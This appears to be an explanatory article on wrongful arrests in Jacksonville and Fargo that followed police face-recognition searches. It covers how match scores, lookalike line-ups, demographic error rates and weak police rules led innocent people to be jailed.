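NIST's published demographic tests measure false matches on high-quality frontal portraits, and false non-matches by comparing medium-quality airport photographs with good portraits. A phone photograph of a monitor is lower quality than either, so an algorithm's error rates in these tests are a poor guide to how often it would find the man in the McDonald's.

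### What an 85% match means

In the second Jacksonville case, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over the sale of a stolen car. His wife says officers told her they had charged him because he "came back as close as 85%" in the face search, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*.

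According to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the sheriff's office calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". That wording makes it easy to mistake the score for the probability that two pictures show the same person, which also depends on how many strangers score as high, and therefore on the size of the gallery.

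An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that one stranger in 10 million scores 85% or more against a given still. Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half of the time, and that when he is, he reaches 85% half of the time. Each search of 40 million faces then returns 0.25 culprits and four innocent people on average at or above 85%. The share of people with such a score who are the culprit is

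$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4} \approx 6\%.$$

In a gallery of 4,000 people, with everything else unchanged, the share would be 99.8%. An algorithm that gave only one stranger in a billion such a score would raise the share in the large gallery to 86%. So an "85% match" can mean that the person is almost certainly innocent or almost certainly guilty, and a detective can't tell which from the score alone.

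Human examiners don't reliably correct the software's wrong matches. The ACLU says that even professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on average in simulated searches. Showing a match score as a percentage may also make examiners less careful, because it looks like a precise measurement.

### Two witnesses and a lookalike

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park, tried to register it and learned it was stolen. According to Atlanta Black Star's *I Lost Everything* (2026), the seller had given him a copy of a forged Georgia identity card. Deputies took a picture of the seller from surveillance footage, and a face search led them to Richardson. The buyer and his brother, who had been at the sale, both picked Richardson out of a photo line-up.

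Prosecutors said the 85% match and the two identifications gave them probable cause, the level of evidence American law requires for an arrest. But time sheets showed that Richardson had been at work almost 400 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. He had spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and at least 50 in Jacksonville. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his ten children.

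Two witnesses normally make a case much stronger than one, so it matters why both were wrong. A line-up contains the suspect and several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. If the police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a tip, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. In a line-up of six photographs, a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six.

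A face search identifies a suspect because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose lineup fillers who look like the suspect, but the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. The ACLU argues that a witness who picks the suspect is therefore only repeating the algorithm's error.

Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the line-up. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If they pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. The next table starts from the 6% in the earlier example and treats the two witnesses as independent.

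| Probability of guilt | If witnesses seldom pick an innocent suspect (10%) | If they often pick a lookalike (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | 6% | 6% |
| After one identification | 33% | 8% |
| After two identifications | 80% | 10% |

A detective who treats the line-ups as ordinary ones will think the suspect is probably guilty when he is probably innocent. Real witnesses to the same event are not fully independent, so the second identification may add even less evidence than the table shows.

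The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had been the deciding factor. It said both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and that deputies had other information, which it did not describe. Spending that long with the seller should help a witness recognise him, but it doesn't help much if he isn't in the line-up, because a witness who clearly remembers a face will also notice the photograph most like it. Without the search, deputies in Jacksonville would have had no apparent reason to show anyone a picture of a man from Charlotte.

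Richardson also says the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If that is true, the line-up was unfair even by ordinary standards.

### The photograph on a forged card

A face search can also start from the wrong picture. In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one card through Clearview AI, which searches pictures copied from the web. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the search returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee.

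Fargo's detectives thought West Fargo had searched the banks' surveillance pictures as well. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that they had "assumed wrongly" (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*). He pointed out that someone who uses a forged card isn't necessarily the person in its photograph.

His explanation doesn't establish whose face was on the card. It could have been the thief's, that of someone whose identity she had stolen, or somebody else's. If the face wasn't the thief's, even a perfect algorithm would return the wrong person when police searched for it.

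Lipps's lawyers say the surveillance pictures should have cleared her anyway, because her face and build differ from the thief's and she has a neck tattoo that the thief did not have. They also say that West Fargo's police had the same lead but, unlike the department that treated it as grounds for an arrest, decided not to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, which relays a Fox News report, adds that, according to the lawsuit, a West Fargo captain called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort".

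US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. Court records show that part of that time also involved probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the face search may not account for all of it. North Dakota then held her on bail of $100,000, which she couldn't pay. Her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and the charges ended on 24 December. She says she had lost her home, her car and her belongings by then.

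She sued the city and its detective for $10 million in September 2026. In the complaint, she says that no witness from the banks had identified her, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*.

Fargo denies breaking the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city argues in its answer to the lawsuit that other agencies ran the searches, that its investigators also used other methods, and that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties it doesn't control. It concedes that its police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training of their own. On 2 December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city wanted the judge to dismiss the case "with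 prejudice", which would prevent Lipps from suing again over the same claims.

The city may win even though its former chief has admitted "investigative errors". A careless investigation does not always violate the Constitution, and the detective also claims qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established rights. After the mistake became known, the department stopped using results from West Fargo's system and increased oversight of such leads.

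### The right face and the wrong person

In another Jacksonville case, the search worked correctly and still led the police to an innocent man. In May 2025, an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl exchanged messages with a man on Skout, a dating app. The man sent two photographs of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager with dark brown hair, whose surname WLRN withholds.

According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the sender had copied the photographs from Nick's Facebook page, and deputies ran them through FACESNXT, which returned Nick as a candidate. The deputies arrested him at work six days after the chat ended.

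This man impersonated someone else just by copying two pictures, whereas the eyeglass researchers needed a model and an optimiser to make a network mistake one person for another. He was presumably trying to deceive the girl he thought he was writing to, but he also deceived the police. A higher threshold, a sharper image or a more accurate network would have made the match with Nick more certain. A liveness check would not have helped either, because the police were searching a stored photograph and nobody was in front of a camera.

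Account records could have led to the sender, but WLRN found no evidence that investigators had requested them, or any phone data, before the arrest. The sender's profile picture didn't match the photographs. He had pleaded guilty to a similar offence in 2019, after investigators identified him partly through his phone number.

Nick spent a night in jail, and a court then ordered him to live apart from his two children, the younger of whom was seven months old. Lost wages and legal fees cost the family $45,000. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges and a judge ordered the record expunged, but the court clerk took more than a year to remove it from a public database.

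It is unclear whether anything similar happened to Richardson. The sheriff's office says it started from surveillance footage. Biometric Update cites a television report in which a deputy compared the footage with the forged Georgia card, but notes that the report leaves out whether the card used Richardson's face. If it did, the buyer might have recognised the man on the card rather than the man who sold him the car.

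### How many people, and who they are

In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after an incorrect face search. The count starts in 2019 and includes Dillon and Richardson, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police reform, said there were at least 16. Nick might not belong in such a count, because the search identified his face correctly.

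These are only the cases that became public, some of them years after the arrest. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St Louis in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Oklahoma police arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Her lawyers say she spent six months in jail. More arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably become public. Other cases may never become public, especially if the defendant pleads guilty or never finds out about the search. Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

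The total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody publishes the number of searches across all American agencies. British figures give an idea of the possible scale, with police running more than 25,000 searches of stored pictures a month on the Police National Database, according to Eurasia Review, or about 300,000 a year. If one search in 100,000 ended in a wrongful arrest, there would be three a year, and at one in 1,000 there would be 300.

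Most of the people in the known American cases are people of colour, and Black people are the largest group, according to Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group. Possible explanations are that police search for Black suspects more often, that Black people make up a larger share of the mugshots, and that the algorithms misidentify them more often. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejects "any assumption" that the technology discriminates by skin tone.

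NIST finds that false match rates vary with age, sex and region of birth even when the photographs are excellent. This is because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to strangers from one group than to strangers from another, perhaps because the training data contained too few people from the higher-scoring group. A search that always returns, say, 20 candidates will include about as many innocent people whatever group the culprit belongs to. But if the best-scoring stranger typically gets 80% in one group and 90% in another, innocent people in the second group will look like stronger matches to a detective.

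NIST explains that underexposure makes it harder to match a dark-skinned person with his own portrait. A dark-skinned culprit may therefore get a lower score, and an innocent man may rank first instead. NIST also says that some search algorithms need separate tests, so only a test of the system Jacksonville uses could confirm the sheriff's statement.

### The rules police already had

Nearly every agency in these cases had access to a warning that a face search is only a lead. The terms of FACESNXT forbid treating a result as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach had a written order from 2022 calling results "strictly investigative leads". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said in 2025 that he would probably kick a detective out of his office for bringing him a face recognition hit as probable cause. Richardson was jailed after that statement, in early 2026, but deputies may have obtained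 the warrant before it.

The Pinellas sheriff's office says its results are never "matches", and calls the failure to investigate them "a people problem". Schwartz thinks the technology is too dangerous for the police to use. West Fargo police reportedly decided not to pursue the Lipps lead, which supports the sheriff's office because it suggests that careful officers can ignore a weak result. But a wrong result from a face search is riskier than an ordinary bad tip, because when the police check it by showing a witness the innocent person's photograph, the witness is likely to identify him.

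The warnings share a loophole because officers can satisfy the rule against relying "solely" on the search by holding a line-up, which looks like a second piece of evidence. According to the ACLU, Jacksonville Beach's order doesn't explain what counts as corroboration, how good the picture must be, how to build a line-up after a search or what to tell the judge.

In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 and held for about 30 hours. As Eurasia Review describes the settlement, police there may not base a line-up on a face search alone, or seek a warrant based only on a search and the resulting line-up. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a face search and a line-up.

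Under Detroit's rules, the McDonald's manager would not have seen Dillon's photograph, and the warrant application would have contained almost no evidence. The case against Richardson would have depended on the "other information" that the sheriff's office did not describe. In Fargo, the detective would have had to write down what else connected Lipps to the thefts, and a supervisor might have noticed which picture West Fargo police had used for the search.

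Eurasia Review suggests that any jurisdiction could test a case by removing the algorithm's suggestion from the file and checking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. This test is harder to apply to Nick's case. The photographs came from the suspect's account and did show Nick, so an officer could argue that they connect him to the offence. The test works only if the officer also needs evidence that the man in the photographs sent them.

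Little evidence yet shows whether Detroit's officers follow the rules. The ACLU names three wrongful arrests there, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, all before the settlement. The absence of later ones is encouraging, but the last one came more than a year before the settlement, and other cases took years to surface. An independent audit of warrant files would be better evidence, because it could find violations that did not lead to a wrongful arrest.

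At least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition altogether. But if a ban doesn't cover requests to other cities, police can still have searches run there. Fargo's police, who were under no ban but had no software of their own, got results from West Fargo, which says it received "numerous requests" from them.

### What the defence gets to see

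A defendant can challenge a search only if he knows about it. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a poor-quality photograph through the Florida system while investigating a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The program rated Willie Allen Lynch a low-confidence match, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and presented him as the likely seller, according to the ACLU. Lynch said the match was false. He could not get enough information before trial to challenge the system or the way the police had used it.

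A defence lawyer would want the original picture, the full candidate list with scores, the name of the algorithm and any notes by the person who chose the candidate. The list matters most because jurors would have a reason to doubt the identification if Lynch's lawyers could show that several other people had scored about as high. In Dillon's case, the ACLU says there is no sign that even the lead investigator asked for the list, so the police might have had little to hand over.

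Disclosure to the defence usually comes after an arrest, which is too late to prevent months in jail. Giving the same information to the judge who signs the warrant would help sooner. An application with the words "one of 50 candidates, from a photograph of a screen" would look much weaker than one with "93% match". This safeguard would still depend on the officer giving an honest and complete account, and on judges knowing what the numbers mean.

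Officers who get this wrong may face few consequences. Prosecutors in Jacksonville keep a Brady List of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. The deputy who arrested Nick is not on it. A spokesman explained to Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, that the list is generally for officers who have been dishonest or arrested, and "not for mistakes". Leaving out mistakes is reasonable for a list about honesty, but it means the list doesn't discourage careless searches.

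Lipps and Richardson were released because of bank records and time sheets, not because anyone showed that the software was wrong. Police could have looked for the same records before making an arrest. Detectives can't always do this first, because asking an employer or a bank might warn a guilty suspect. But Richardson's warrant was for a car sale and Lipps's was for bank fraud, and both suspects lived outside the state where the crime took place, which was reason enough to check whether they had ever travelled there.
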